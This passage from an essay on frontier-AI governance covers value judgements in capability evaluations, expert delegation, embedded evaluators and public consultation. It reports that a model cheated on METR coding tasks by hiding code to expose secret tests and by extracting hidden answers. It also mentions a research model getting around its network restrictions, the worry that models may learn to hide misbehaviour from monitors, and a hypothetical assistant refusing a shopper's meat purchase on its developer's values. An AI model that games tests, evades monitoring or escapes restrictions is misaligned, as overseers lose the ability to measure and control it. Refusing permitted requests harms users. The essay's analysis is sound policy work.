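Something similar happened in June 2026, when METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, was trying to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor. As Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* explains, METR gives a model more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, then works out the task length, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

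Sol cheated at a higher rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol's early submissions contained hidden code that revealed details of the secret tests it had to pass. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR could treat these attempts in three ways.

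| How METR treats the cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| As missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks |

The highest estimate is more than 20 times the lowest, and all of them come from the same runs of the same model. By the standard method, Transformer notes, Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, and behind the more capable Claude Mythos. If a safety framework required a halt at 100 hours, the choice of scoring method would decide whether Sol could go ahead. (OpenAI's framework has no such rule.)

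There are technical reasons for choosing one method over another. A model that copies a hidden answer has not shown that it could have written the answer itself, which is a good reason to count the attempt as a failure. However, it has shown that it can find and exploit a weakness, which is part of what makes a model dangerous. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the most informative long tasks, so that choice may not be neutral either. An evaluator who most fears missing a dangerous ability has reason to look hard at the high figure, while one who most fears delaying a harmless product has reason to prefer the low one.

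METR didn't consider any of the figures robust. It still concluded that Sol fell short of OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI that improves itself, and it did not think the model could fully automate AI research. It based this on other test scores and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. The final judgement can therefore be stable even when a measurement is not, but readers have to trust METR's assessment of the other evidence, including test scores supplied by OpenAI, whose model it was evaluating.

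They also have to trust the terms under which the report was published. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR understood the review to be a check for confidential information and says it changed no conclusions as a result. But OpenAI would have had a legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

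Douglas's argument suggests that evaluators should make these value judgements themselves, because she thinks scientists have the same duty as everyone else to consider how their mistakes might affect other people. They could be exempt if society valued knowledge above everything else, but it limits experiments on people and has cancelled expensive physics projects. Outsiders could weigh the consequences for the scientists, but Douglas thinks the drawbacks would outweigh the benefits. She is probably right if this means assigning an outsider to every scientist. However, a public body could state in advance which error it considers worse, and evaluators could then score doubtful cases accordingly.

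### Reporting probabilities and hedged claims

Jeffrey agreed that accepting a hypothesis involves value judgements, and concluded that scientists should neither accept nor reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and leave the choice to the people who have to act. In his example, a doctor wants to give a batch of polio vaccine to children and a vet wants to give it to pet monkeys, but the batch might contain active virus. If a scientist declares it safe or unsafe for every purpose, the verdict will be wrong for one of them. The scientist should instead tell both how likely the batch is to contain active virus, so that each can decide by what is at stake for their own patients.

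This arrangement is attractive for AI releases because two governments could take the same 0.5% estimate and make opposite decisions without either needing to accuse the evaluators of bias.

Rudner had answered this argument in advance, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability of 0.5% has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is 0.5%. Jeffrey replied that scientists have no more business accepting hypotheses of that kind than any other, which doesn't explain what they are doing when they write the number down. He acknowledged that his position needed a satisfactory theory of probability, would be hard to put into practice, and looked little like real science, since physics textbooks state their laws without attaching a degree of confirmation. He counted Rudner's objection among the weightiest and allowed that such difficulties might be fatal to his own view, but he thought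 Rudner's view would still fail.

Douglas adds that a scientist who estimates the uncertainty in a result must decide whether that estimate is good enough, so the value judgement remains, but fewer people will see it. Sometimes scientists can't make the estimate at all. For example, studies of disease often rely on death certificates, which are particularly unreliable for some rare cancers, and nobody knows the error rate well enough to account for it in the analysis. Katie Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, agrees with critics that Rudner's original argument had faults, but concludes that people who advise policy makers must still make value judgements for practical reasons.

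How much this matters depends on how much the second judgement could change the result. If the limit is 1% and the doubt is whether the risk is 0.5% or 0.6%, nobody needs to consult the public about the difference. METR's doubt was much larger. *Making Uncertainties Explicit* similarly argues that Jeffrey's division of labour can work where choices of method add little further uncertainty and where people are unlikely to manipulate or misunderstand the reported uncertainty. Frontier AI often fails the first condition, and the second is doubtful when a company announces its own results before a launch.

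Gregor Betz's *In defence of the value free ideal* (2013) offers a different way to keep the separation. He thinks Rudner's argument works only if scientists must give policy makers plain answers, such as that dioxin does or does not cause cancer. They can instead hedge by giving a range, saying only that something is possible, or making a result conditional on an assumption. They don't have to give a probability if the evidence won't support one. Betz wants the separation for democratic reasons, since he thinks elected institutions should set a society's goals rather than a handful of experts.

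Betz's model is the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Its guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the lowest, scientists understand a process poorly and should say so. As they learn more, they can report whether a quantity will rise or fall, then its order of magnitude, then a range, then a likelihood, and finally a full probability distribution. Betz imagines a "frank scientist" who tells a government which consequences are possible under each policy and which she can rule out, then lets the government decide how cautious to be. He thinks scientists can qualify their claims enough to make them as certain as the fact that coal burns.

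METR came close to following this advice. It published three results, each based on a different way of treating the cheating, and warned readers not to rely on any of them. But a capability threshold requires a yes-or-no answer, so someone had to turn the hedged findings into a verdict, and METR did. At OpenAI, the internal Safety Advisory Group does this job. Betz's scheme would leave the verdict to someone with a democratic mandate, which nobody in the process currently has.

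In *To Hedge or Not to Hedge* (2024), Zina Ward and Kathleen Creel collect and endorse other philosophers' answers to Betz. The main one is that very few useful claims are as certain as "coal burns". Ward and Creel's example is a forecast that the average surface temperature will change by between −5°C and 15°C over the next century, which is nearly certain to be true but useless for planning a flood defence. Advice that states every assumption can also become too complex for anyone but an expert to follow. Scientists may not notice all the values in their own work, so they can't hedge against them all. They can be uncertain even about what is possible. Calling a claim "beyond reasonable doubt" also requires someone to decide which doubts are reasonable.

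These answers seem to defeat the strong form of Betz's view, that hedging removes values altogether, but they are much weaker objections to hedging itself. Ward and Creel still recommend hedging in many cases, because a hedged claim can rest on standards of evaluation that most of the public shares, so people with different values can use it as a reason. Someone who disagrees with METR's treatment of cheating can look up the figure under another method. If METR had published only the 11.3-hour figure, outsiders would have had much less information with which to challenge it.

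### What the testers didn't look for

Rudner mentioned a simpler argument, which he thought too weak, that science involves values because scientists must choose which problems to study. Its critics reply that this choice comes before the scientific work begins, which may be a fair reply in a dispute about the nature of science. But for a release decision, the choice of problem can matter more than anything that happens in the laboratory, because testers can't report a danger they never looked for.

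OpenAI's framework sets capability thresholds in only three areas. A model could do great harm in some other way, for example by making millions of people dependent on it, without crossing any threshold. The high bar for severe harm also excludes many dangers that would matter a good deal to the people affected. These choices may be reasonable for a company with limited staff, but they determine which harms are reported, and readers can mistake an omission for evidence of safety.

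METR also had to choose what to emphasize, and it focused more on what Sol could do than on the model's tendency to misbehave. It thought that the risk of catastrophe from current models was limited more by their capabilities than by their tendencies, though it expects tendencies to matter more as models improve. Another evaluator could defend the opposite emphasis, which would have produced different evidence about the same model.

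Research priorities affect the evidence years before anyone tests a model. METR was partly reassured that Sol's misbehaviour was so obvious, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. It gave OpenAI some of the credit for monitoring its internal use of models extensively and for not training them on their written reasoning in a way that might teach them to hide their intentions. A developer that had spent the same money on speed could have had a model that looked better behaved because nobody could see what it was doing. METR says it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It doesn't think a conventional test before release can settle the matter, because the evaluator would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

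*The Democratic Control of the Scientific Control of Politics* finds value judgements at every stage of research, from setting the agenda to applying the results, and concludes that the public should have a say in those judgements. It also gives a reason to involve people who know the circumstances. Farmers and families downstream may know how people actually use a fertiliser in their area, which laboratory scientists may be unable to find out. Similarly, the hospital technicians in the earlier release example knew how long old software takes to repair.

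The philosophers of science Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz developed the theory of *post-normal science* for problems where the facts are uncertain, people dispute the values, the stakes are high and the decision is urgent, a description that closely fits frontier AI. They argued that in such cases specialists' review of one another's work is not enough, and that an "extended peer community" that includes the people affected should help judge the quality of the evidence. But a group with a direct interest in the result can also attack sound evidence, and the theory gives no simple way to tell useful criticism from lobbying. The case for involving affected people is therefore stronger when they propose harms to test for than when they dispute the results afterwards.

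### Who should set the limit

The 2024 AI Seoul Summit, a meeting of governments and companies, aimed to define the point at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without further protection. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) reports that, as of January 2026, no published set of thresholds was universally accepted. The paper says that setting them still requires input from companies, academics, civil society and other countries. In the meantime, it recommends combining tests of a model's abilities with analysis of who might attack and what damage would result.

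Meanwhile, AI companies set thresholds themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the rules of one developer, which promises to stop development if a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios and the company cannot reduce the risk. The company assesses the remaining risk and, below the critical level, also weighs the risks against the benefits. It therefore handles both the technical and the political parts of the decision.

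Choosing the word "uniquely" is a judgement about acceptable risk. If a rival's model already makes an attack possible, a second model that does the same no longer enables it uniquely. Suppose five companies each release a model with an independent 0.5% chance of causing a disaster. Each model is below a limit of 1%, but the chance of at least one disaster is about 2.5%. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) lists this build-up of risk across the industry as an unsolved problem. A company can't solve it by limiting the risk from its own models, which is one reason someone outside the company needs to set the limit.

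*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes that companies and governments set thresholds through deliberation among many interested groups. It also warns that a capability threshold can contain a decision about tolerable risk without stating it. A limit on how high a model may score on a cyber test looks technical, but whoever chose it had to decide, perhaps without noticing, how much danger to accept.

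The same work sensibly recommends wide safety margins to allow for errors in the estimates, but somebody has to choose how wide. If the public accepts a 1% risk and an evaluator adds a tenfold margin, the working limit becomes 0.1%, and a model with an estimated risk of 0.5% stays blocked. The evaluator has reversed the public's decision through what looks like ordinary caution. A mandate should therefore state the margin as well as the limit, or at least state how sure evaluators must be that the true risk is below the limit.

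*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* acknowledges that nobody has established how to define an acceptable level of risk for frontier AI that is meaningfully connected to actual harm. It includes affected members of the public among the groups that should work on this problem. But for the problem of how to trade competing goals against each other in decisions such as deployment, it names only company teams, academics and risk specialists. The public seems to belong on that list too, because whether to accept a greater chance of attack in exchange for quicker medical research is as much a question for them as the acceptable level of risk is. Decision theorists can clarify the trade-off, but they have no special authority to settle it.

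### Keeping the separation as a working rule

Values may shape the evidence, but an episode from the 1980s shows the danger of letting politicians revise it. Staff at the US Environmental Protection Agency had prepared a recommendation on formaldehyde, a chemical that had caused cancer in rats. Then the Reagan administration took office and appointed a new head of the agency. Deborah Mayo (1988), in *Toward a more objective understanding of the evidence of carcinogenic risk*, recounts that new staff reassessed the hazard data before the new head signed anything. They erased the highest risk estimates, played down the positive rat studies, and emphasised human studies that had found no effect.

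A new administration may legitimately decide to accept more risk from formaldehyde. It can then say so, and voters can object. By changing the estimates, its staff made a political choice look like a scientific finding. The separation made this visible because someone could compare the changed data with the earlier version. So the person who sets the acceptable risk should not be able to edit the measurements, even if the measurements contain some value judgements.

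The rest of the separation is best checked case by case. The evaluators list the methods that a competent specialist could defend, calculate the result under each one, and see whether the decision changes. Suppose three such methods give probabilities of disaster of 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.8%. If the limit is 1%, release is acceptable under all three, and if it is 0.1%, release is acceptable under none, so the experts can choose the method themselves. If the limit is 0.4%, release is acceptable under only one. The choice of method then determines the decision, so whoever set the limit should choose the method.

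A company that wants to release a model could leave the most alarming method off the list, and an opponent could insist on including an absurd one. An outside evaluator should therefore help draw up the list before the results come in, and publish it with reasons. The list won't be perfect. METR, for example, could probably have written a rule for handling cheating in advance, but not one that anticipated every way Sol would cheat.

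The check also misses any harm nobody thought to test for, so people outside the company need a chance to add harms to the list while there is still time to build tests for them. When a dispute about method arises a few days before a planned release, there may be no time to send it back to anyone. The outcome then depends on who bears the burden of proof, so the people who set the mandate should assign that burden before the first test.

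## When to delegate to experts, and on what conditions

Once someone has set the acceptable risk and the burden of proof, specialists still have to run the tests, read the logs and be ready to stop a training run at any hour. The public can't do that work, but it can decide how much of it to delegate, to whom, and how outsiders would find out if the specialists did it badly or to benefit someone other than the public.

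### The case for leaving it to specialists

Walter Lippmann, the American journalist whose doubts about ordinary citizens John Dewey tried to answer, argued in *Public Opinion* (1922) and *The Phantom Public* (1925) that democratic theory assumed a citizen with a sound opinion on every public question. He thought no such person existed, because people have jobs and families and know about most public affairs only from short, simplified reports. Lippmann counted himself among them. He wanted specialists to establish the facts and officials to act on them. The public would step in mainly when something had visibly gone wrong, by backing the people in charge or their opponents.

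Frontier AI fits his description well. Few people could have found the code that GPT-5.6 Sol hid in its test submissions, even after a few days of briefing. Speed also matters. When a research model at OpenAI got around its network restrictions in September 2026, staff had minutes to react, while recruiting and briefing a citizens' assembly usually takes months.

Some of the evidence is also risky to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unreleased models' results, training data and staff interviews. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder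 quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), said that publishing exactly what drives the speedup would risk giving other developers a roadmap. If he is right, someone has to examine that evidence on the public's behalf. He also called the material commercially sensitive, and readers can't tell which reason explains any particular deletion.

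The fourth reason is consistency. Many governments let independent central banks set interest rates because a minister facing an election is tempted to cut them, even if that causes inflation later. A company about to launch a product is similarly tempted to relax a safety rule. Specialists with a fixed mandate and no launch date could hold to the rule. This argument supports delegating to experts outside the company, but not to a safety team that the chief executive can overrule.

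In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2023), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich opposes the demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI, from design to deployment. He gives five objections. Broad participation, he argues, doesn't answer any real demand for legitimacy, and it duplicates existing institutions. It uses up time and money, which itself leads to injustice. Participants can also overlook moral problems and create new ones. And broad participation is the wrong remedy for the injustices that lead people to call for it. He would rather make the administrative and executive parts of government more democratic.

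The point about duplication is persuasive for ordinary uses of AI. A hiring tool, for example, already has to comply with discrimination law. Frontier AI has far fewer such institutions, and companies themselves wrote most of the rules that governed GPT-6 Astra. The point about legitimacy is also weaker for frontier AI. An AI company doesn't command anyone as a state does, but when it accepts some chance of a serious attack on hospitals, it imposes that risk on patients who never agreed to it. Himmelreich's worry about the burden of participation is harder to dismiss. People with time to participate are not a fair sample of those at risk, and reviewing one company's release takes time they could spend on other things. His own remedy also requires deciding what would make an expert body democratic enough.

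### Dewey's answer, and some later ones

Replying to Lippmann in *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), Dewey accepted much of his description of modern citizens but not his remedy. He wrote that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. He argued that experts who lose touch with the public become a class with its own interests and start to solve the wrong problems. He didn't expect citizens to do the research themselves, but they needed to be able to judge what other people's findings meant for their common concerns, and he thought better public communication could make that possible.

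Dewey's point that the wearer knows best where the shoe pinches explains why hospital technicians belong in a discussion of cyber risk. It applies less well to dangers that nobody has experienced yet. A patient can report that a hospital closed for a week, but nobody has lived through an AI system escaping human control. The public depends on forecasters to assess harms of that kind.

The philosopher David Estlund later argued that rule by those who know best can't be legitimate, because people will always reasonably disagree about who knows best. Holst and Molander's *Public deliberation and the fact of expertise* lists this among four worries that the political theorist Robert Dahl raised about rule by guardians. The others are that nobody is an expert in morals, that experts are biased and make mistakes, and that outsiders can't tell whether experts are acting on their knowledge or on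 some private interest.

Holst and Molander answer that these are problems for democracy as well. A citizens' assembly that refuses to defer to any official body still has to decide which witnesses to believe, and its members know no more about those witnesses than other citizens do. They also argue that the difficulty of telling experts from non-experts doesn't show that there is no difference. Modern societies depend on experts whatever their constitutions say, so they have to design institutions that make it likely that the experts really are experts and use their competence in the right way.

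This seems correct as far as it goes, and it limits what Lippmann's argument can prove. He showed that citizens need specialists, but not that they should accept whichever specialists are already in place.

### Experts who work for the company, and experts who disagree

The specialists with the most direct knowledge of frontier AI models usually work for the companies that develop them. They have seen unreleased models and training data that no university researcher has seen. Many also hold company shares whose value depends on the next release.

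Holst and Molander use the philosopher Alvin Goldman's list of ways a lay person can choose between rival experts. She can consider who argues better, how many other experts agree, who has been right before, and who has an interest in the answer. None of these is decisive, since an expert with a financial interest may still be right and may know much more than a disinterested one.

Inside knowledge doesn't guarantee good judgement either. Infobae reports that Anthropic employees estimated in informal Slack polls that the latest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little effort and one person's speedup is not the whole company's. Well-informed outsiders had erred in the other direction. Mowshowitz recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration,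 and that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Agreement among experts adds evidence only if they reached their judgments separately. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of being right on a yes-or-no question. If 11 of them judge independently, the majority will be right about 92% of the time. If all 11 rely on the same company's report, the chance stays at 70%. Independent access to evidence is therefore more useful than another panel of well-known experts.

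Experts disagree on the largest questions, including when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. The Forecasting Research Institute surveyed a panel of AI experts in spring 2026, and their median date for AGI, assuming it arrives before 2100, was 2050. Members of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, put their medians for an "automated coder" around the end of this decade. These dates are for different events. The institute's AGI has to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, while an automated coder only has to replace the programmers at an AI company. Both forecasts could be right if AI automates programming soon but takes another 20 years to match professionals in law, teaching and management. The AI Futures group doesn't expect such a long wait, because its members think automated coding would speed up the rest of AI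 research, so the two groups do disagree, though by less than the two dates suggest.

A government that defers to divided experts may still have to decide how much weight to give each camp. Suppose it can pay for protections that will be useful only if AI research is automated by 2030. The protections are worth buying if the probability of that is higher than their cost divided by the loss they would prevent. One camp of experts puts the probability at 10% and another at 60%. If the protections cost 5% of the loss, both forecasts justify buying them and the government can ignore the dispute. If they cost 30%, only the higher forecast does. An equal average of the two forecasts is 35%, which favours buying, but giving the lower forecast three times the weight of the higher one reduces the average to 22.5%, which favours waiting.

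A minister who claims to be following the experts in this last case has herself chosen how much weight to give each camp. She may have good grounds, such as one camp's better record on earlier questions, but she should state them. If neither camp has a better record, the choice depends on which mistake would be worse. This is again the problem of inductive risk, and the choice needs a public mandate.

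### Five conditions for delegation

Delegation works best where specialists with different politics would mostly reach the same answer, where delay or publication would itself do harm, and where someone else has already set the goal. Even then, people need a way to notice when it has gone wrong. Holst and Molander think theorists have paid too little attention to making experts accountable, a problem that administrative law, the rules governing public agencies, has long had to address. Their work and administrative law together suggest five conditions.

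The experts' mandate has to be limited. American courts require Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, although they have applied the test leniently. An instruction to keep the yearly chance of a severe attack below a stated figure would easily pass, whereas experts told to "release responsibly" would have to decide for themselves what they had been asked to do.

The experts also have to publish reasons that address the obvious alternatives. In 1981 the US road safety agency dropped a rule that would have required new cars to have airbags or automatic seat belts. It reasoned that carmakers would mostly fit automatic belts that drivers could detach, which might save few lives. Two years later, in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*, the Supreme Court held that the agency should have explained why it didn't simply require airbags. The judges could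 notice that a reason was missing without knowing more about car crashes than the engineers did, and a competent journalist or citizens' panel could do the same with an AI company's release decision.

People who quote Lippmann in favour of experts tend to forget that he set conditions for their independence. He wanted a government's fact-finding staff to be separate from the officials who used the facts, and thought the staff's independence depended on their funds, tenure and access to the files. If an official can cut off their funds, dismiss them or deny them access to the files, they will produce the findings the official wants.

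Outside review means other specialists can see enough of the evidence to reach a different conclusion. Unlike independence, it protects against honest mistakes.

Finally, whoever gave the mandate must be able to take it back. This conflicts with consistency, because experts who can lose their jobs over any unpopular decision will behave like politicians. Central banks offer a reasonable compromise. A legislature can rewrite the bank's mandate and appoint new officials when terms end, but it doesn't vote on each interest rate decision. An AI evaluator could similarly have a fixed term and a mandate that comes up for renewal on a known date.

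### The evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give independent evaluators continuing, employee-like access to the company's systems. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same pledge within hours. The argument for these "embedded evaluators" is that testing a finished model comes too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development than any test of a final version. The point is sound, though Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, was seeking such a role when it published this.

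Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports, citing two unnamed people, that on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control over evaluators' publications. Anthropic said this didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over the full text of reports.

Ten days later Anthropic gave a team from METR employee-level access to its models. The terms are described in CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. On 16 November OpenAI admitted evaluators from Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces Apollo's conditions, and *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State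 Public Radio, 2026) covers the limits on talking to staff.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people, for four months |
| Access | Tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems |
| Conversations with staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as they would with colleagues | Pre-approved staff; Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk with others |
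| Publication | No prior approval | Two reports; nothing learned from staff unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| What the company may remove | Narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of model design | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |

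Anthropic's terms are better on access and publication, but they apply only to the highest of its three tiers of evaluators, which so far includes only METR. Evaluators in the lowest tier, such as the biosafety group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish.

According to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, no assessor at OpenAI can read the internal Slack, and only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Tomek Korbak called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly. He had been OpenAI's technical contact for the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack and was one of three safety employees the company had fired, so he knows the subject well and has reason to be angry. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for these evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and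 that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Four months of restricted access still falls short of the access an employee has.

The work looks useful. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR will study alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, while Transluce will look for gaps in the company's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, so it is closer to a contractor than a public watchdog, even if it publishes some of what it learns.

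Anthropic also has a problem with evaluators' financial independence. In September it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly and already runs a joint business group with it. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists independence as a requirement, including that evaluators hold no shares in the company. Accenture fails the funding part of Lippmann's test of funds, tenure and files. METR does better, but its access to the files still depends on Anthropic's goodwill.

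Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR under an earlier arrangement that allowed Anthropic to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. The acceleration study, by contrast, was heavily redacted, although Anthropic let METR state its main conclusions freely. McCandlish has said that this study was separate from the embedded evaluations, so it can't show how the new terms will work. METR disclosed the redactions and listed what it could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing, but other specialists cannot check METR's reasoning without that evidence. McCandlish accepted that the redactions make checking harder and said he thought the trade-off was right. A second evaluator with the same access could review the full evidence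 without revealing it to competitors, which would meet the condition of outside review with little loss of secrecy.

In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), Landemore and Taiwan's cyber ambassador Audrey Tang object that companies engage the evaluators who judge them and define the risk thresholds those evaluators use. Landemore and Tang doubt that such evaluations could reassure a rival company, let alone a rival government, and they want a global citizens' assembly to act as a more credible witness.

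Anthropic's partial answer, given to Reuters, is that established evaluators control their own methods, criteria and conclusions, so METR could in principle apply a stricter standard than Anthropic's. METR has also shown some independence by publicly contradicting Anthropic under Anthropic's own criteria. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

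But Landemore and Tang are right about the mandate. METR can report that Anthropic has crossed a line, but Anthropic still decides where the line is and what happens next. Better access wouldn't change that, and it wouldn't give the Chinese government much more reason to trust six people whom an American company let in.

The public also lacks the power to revoke. A company can end an evaluator's access, but voters can't replace a weak evaluator or act on a strong one's findings. Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026) quotes Bogen, who runs an AI governance group in Washington, as saying that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would embed evaluators in frontier companies by law. California has gone further in practice. Jefferson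 Public Radio's *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that the governor signed laws in September to set standards for independent verifiers and create a registry of evaluators. He also asked a group of experts whether to make embedding compulsory. If a public body chose evaluators from such a registry and paid them from a levy on the companies, the worst conflict of interest would be removed. A law would still have to specify what a company must do when evaluators find a problem.

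### The UN's panel and its Global Dialogue

The United Nations has set up two bodies, one for scientific assessment and one for policy discussion. Its scientific panel on AI has 40 members from different disciplines and regions, and published its first assessment on 1 July 2026. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society, first met in Geneva the following week. According to Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, the panel assembles the evidence and the Dialogue turns it into direction for policy makers. Finlay co-led one of the Dialogue's sessions, so her account describes what the organisers hope for.

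Separating the panel from the Dialogue is sensible. The General Assembly's resolution of August 2025 asks the panel for reports that are relevant to policy but don't prescribe it. A minister who dislikes a finding can reject the policy it seems to call for, but can't rewrite the finding at the Dialogue the way political appointees rewrote the formaldehyde estimates in the 1980s. Members serve for three years in their personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest, and no more than two can share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel therefore does fairly well on having a limited mandate, independent members and a way to replace them. According to Finlay, all 193 member states support the resolution. That support gives the panel a public authority that no evaluator hired by a company can claim.

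The panel can't require OpenAI or Anthropic to show it an unreleased model, and most of what METR saw between August and October would never reach it. An annual assessment is also far too slow for a release decision. But it can establish what researchers know and where they disagree on questions such as how well safeguards work in general, which would help a government that has to weigh rival forecasts.

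METR has the files but lacks the panel's public mandate, and the panel does not have the files. They could help each other if the panel recommended minimum standards for evaluators' access and independence, governments agreed on them through the Dialogue, and national laws required companies to comply. Evaluators could then report against a standard that no company had written. Governments would still have to decide how much risk the standard allows. The Dialogue lets them discuss this but does not oblige any of them to consult their own citizens.

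## Which questions to put to the public

People can say how much risk from frontier AI they would accept, and can judge afterwards whether a company kept to that limit, but few could work out how a model escaped its sandbox. The usual reasons for consulting the public don't all support the same questions, so the choice of questions depends on why the government is consulting them.

### What each reason for asking would justify

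The most familiar reason to consult the public is fairness. People who have to live with a decision have a claim to a say in it, even if their input doesn't improve the result. A patient whose hospital might be attacked therefore has a claim to a say in how much risk is acceptable and whose losses count most. She has no such claim over what a test measured, because a measurement isn't a decision imposed on her. More people have this claim than most organisers would invite. For example, an AI model released in California can help someone attack a hospital in Kenya, so patients there have the same claim.

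Another reason to involve the public is that varied groups notice more. This justifies inviting people for what they know, like the hospital technicians in the earlier example, while there is still time to use that knowledge. Inviting them for this reason doesn't require a fair sample of the population or a vote, and a mixed enough panel of specialists might notice just as much.

Participation can also make decisions last. People are less likely to try to overturn a rule if they accept how it was made, and companies can plan around a rule that is likely to last. To get this benefit, organisers need a procedure that the likely losers accept before they know the result. But a lasting rule may still be a bad one, and a limit that everyone has accepted can be hard to correct when the evidence changes.

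### Would experts in ethics do better?

Someone who agrees that acceptable risk isn't a technical question could still want ethicists to answer it. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) considers whether such experts should choose the principles that AI models follow. It compares democratic approaches, in which the people affected choose the principles, with "epistocratic" ones, which defer to moral theories or to experts in them.

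Reasonable people disagree about what is right, and even about whether moral questions have a single right answer, so nobody can justify a model's principles by proving them correct. Supporters of democratic approaches hope that a fair procedure can justify them instead.

Some advocates of democracy argue that crowds find better answers, and cite Condorcet's jury theorem. Suppose 10,001 people vote independently on a yes-or-no question. If each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98% of the time, but if each has a 49% chance, that falls to about 2%. Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters influence one another, and that the argument needs evidence that voters do better than chance on moral questions. Experts could also get the same benefit by voting among themselves. And the theorem assumes that there is a correct answer, so people who argue for democracy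 because they doubt that one exists can't easily rely on it.

An argument from coercion looks more promising to Steingrüber and Baum. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for a shopper because its developer thinks eating meat is wrong. The developer has restricted what she can do based on a standard she doesn't share. To make this a case for democracy, supporters of the argument have to show that a model's principles can coerce its users, that the coercion would be unjustified, that a democratic procedure would justify it, and that experts couldn't deal with it some other way. Steingrüber and Baum find problems with all four claims.

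If the shopper can easily use another assistant or go to the shop herself, the refusal doesn't coerce her, any more than a vegan supermarket coerces its customers. A government could therefore prevent the coercion by making sure people have a choice of models, without asking anyone about principles. Democratic procedures also rest on values that some people may reject, such as giving everyone an equal vote. And people who disagree deeply may agree only on principles too general to guide a model, so somebody would have to add to them, which would bring back the original problem.

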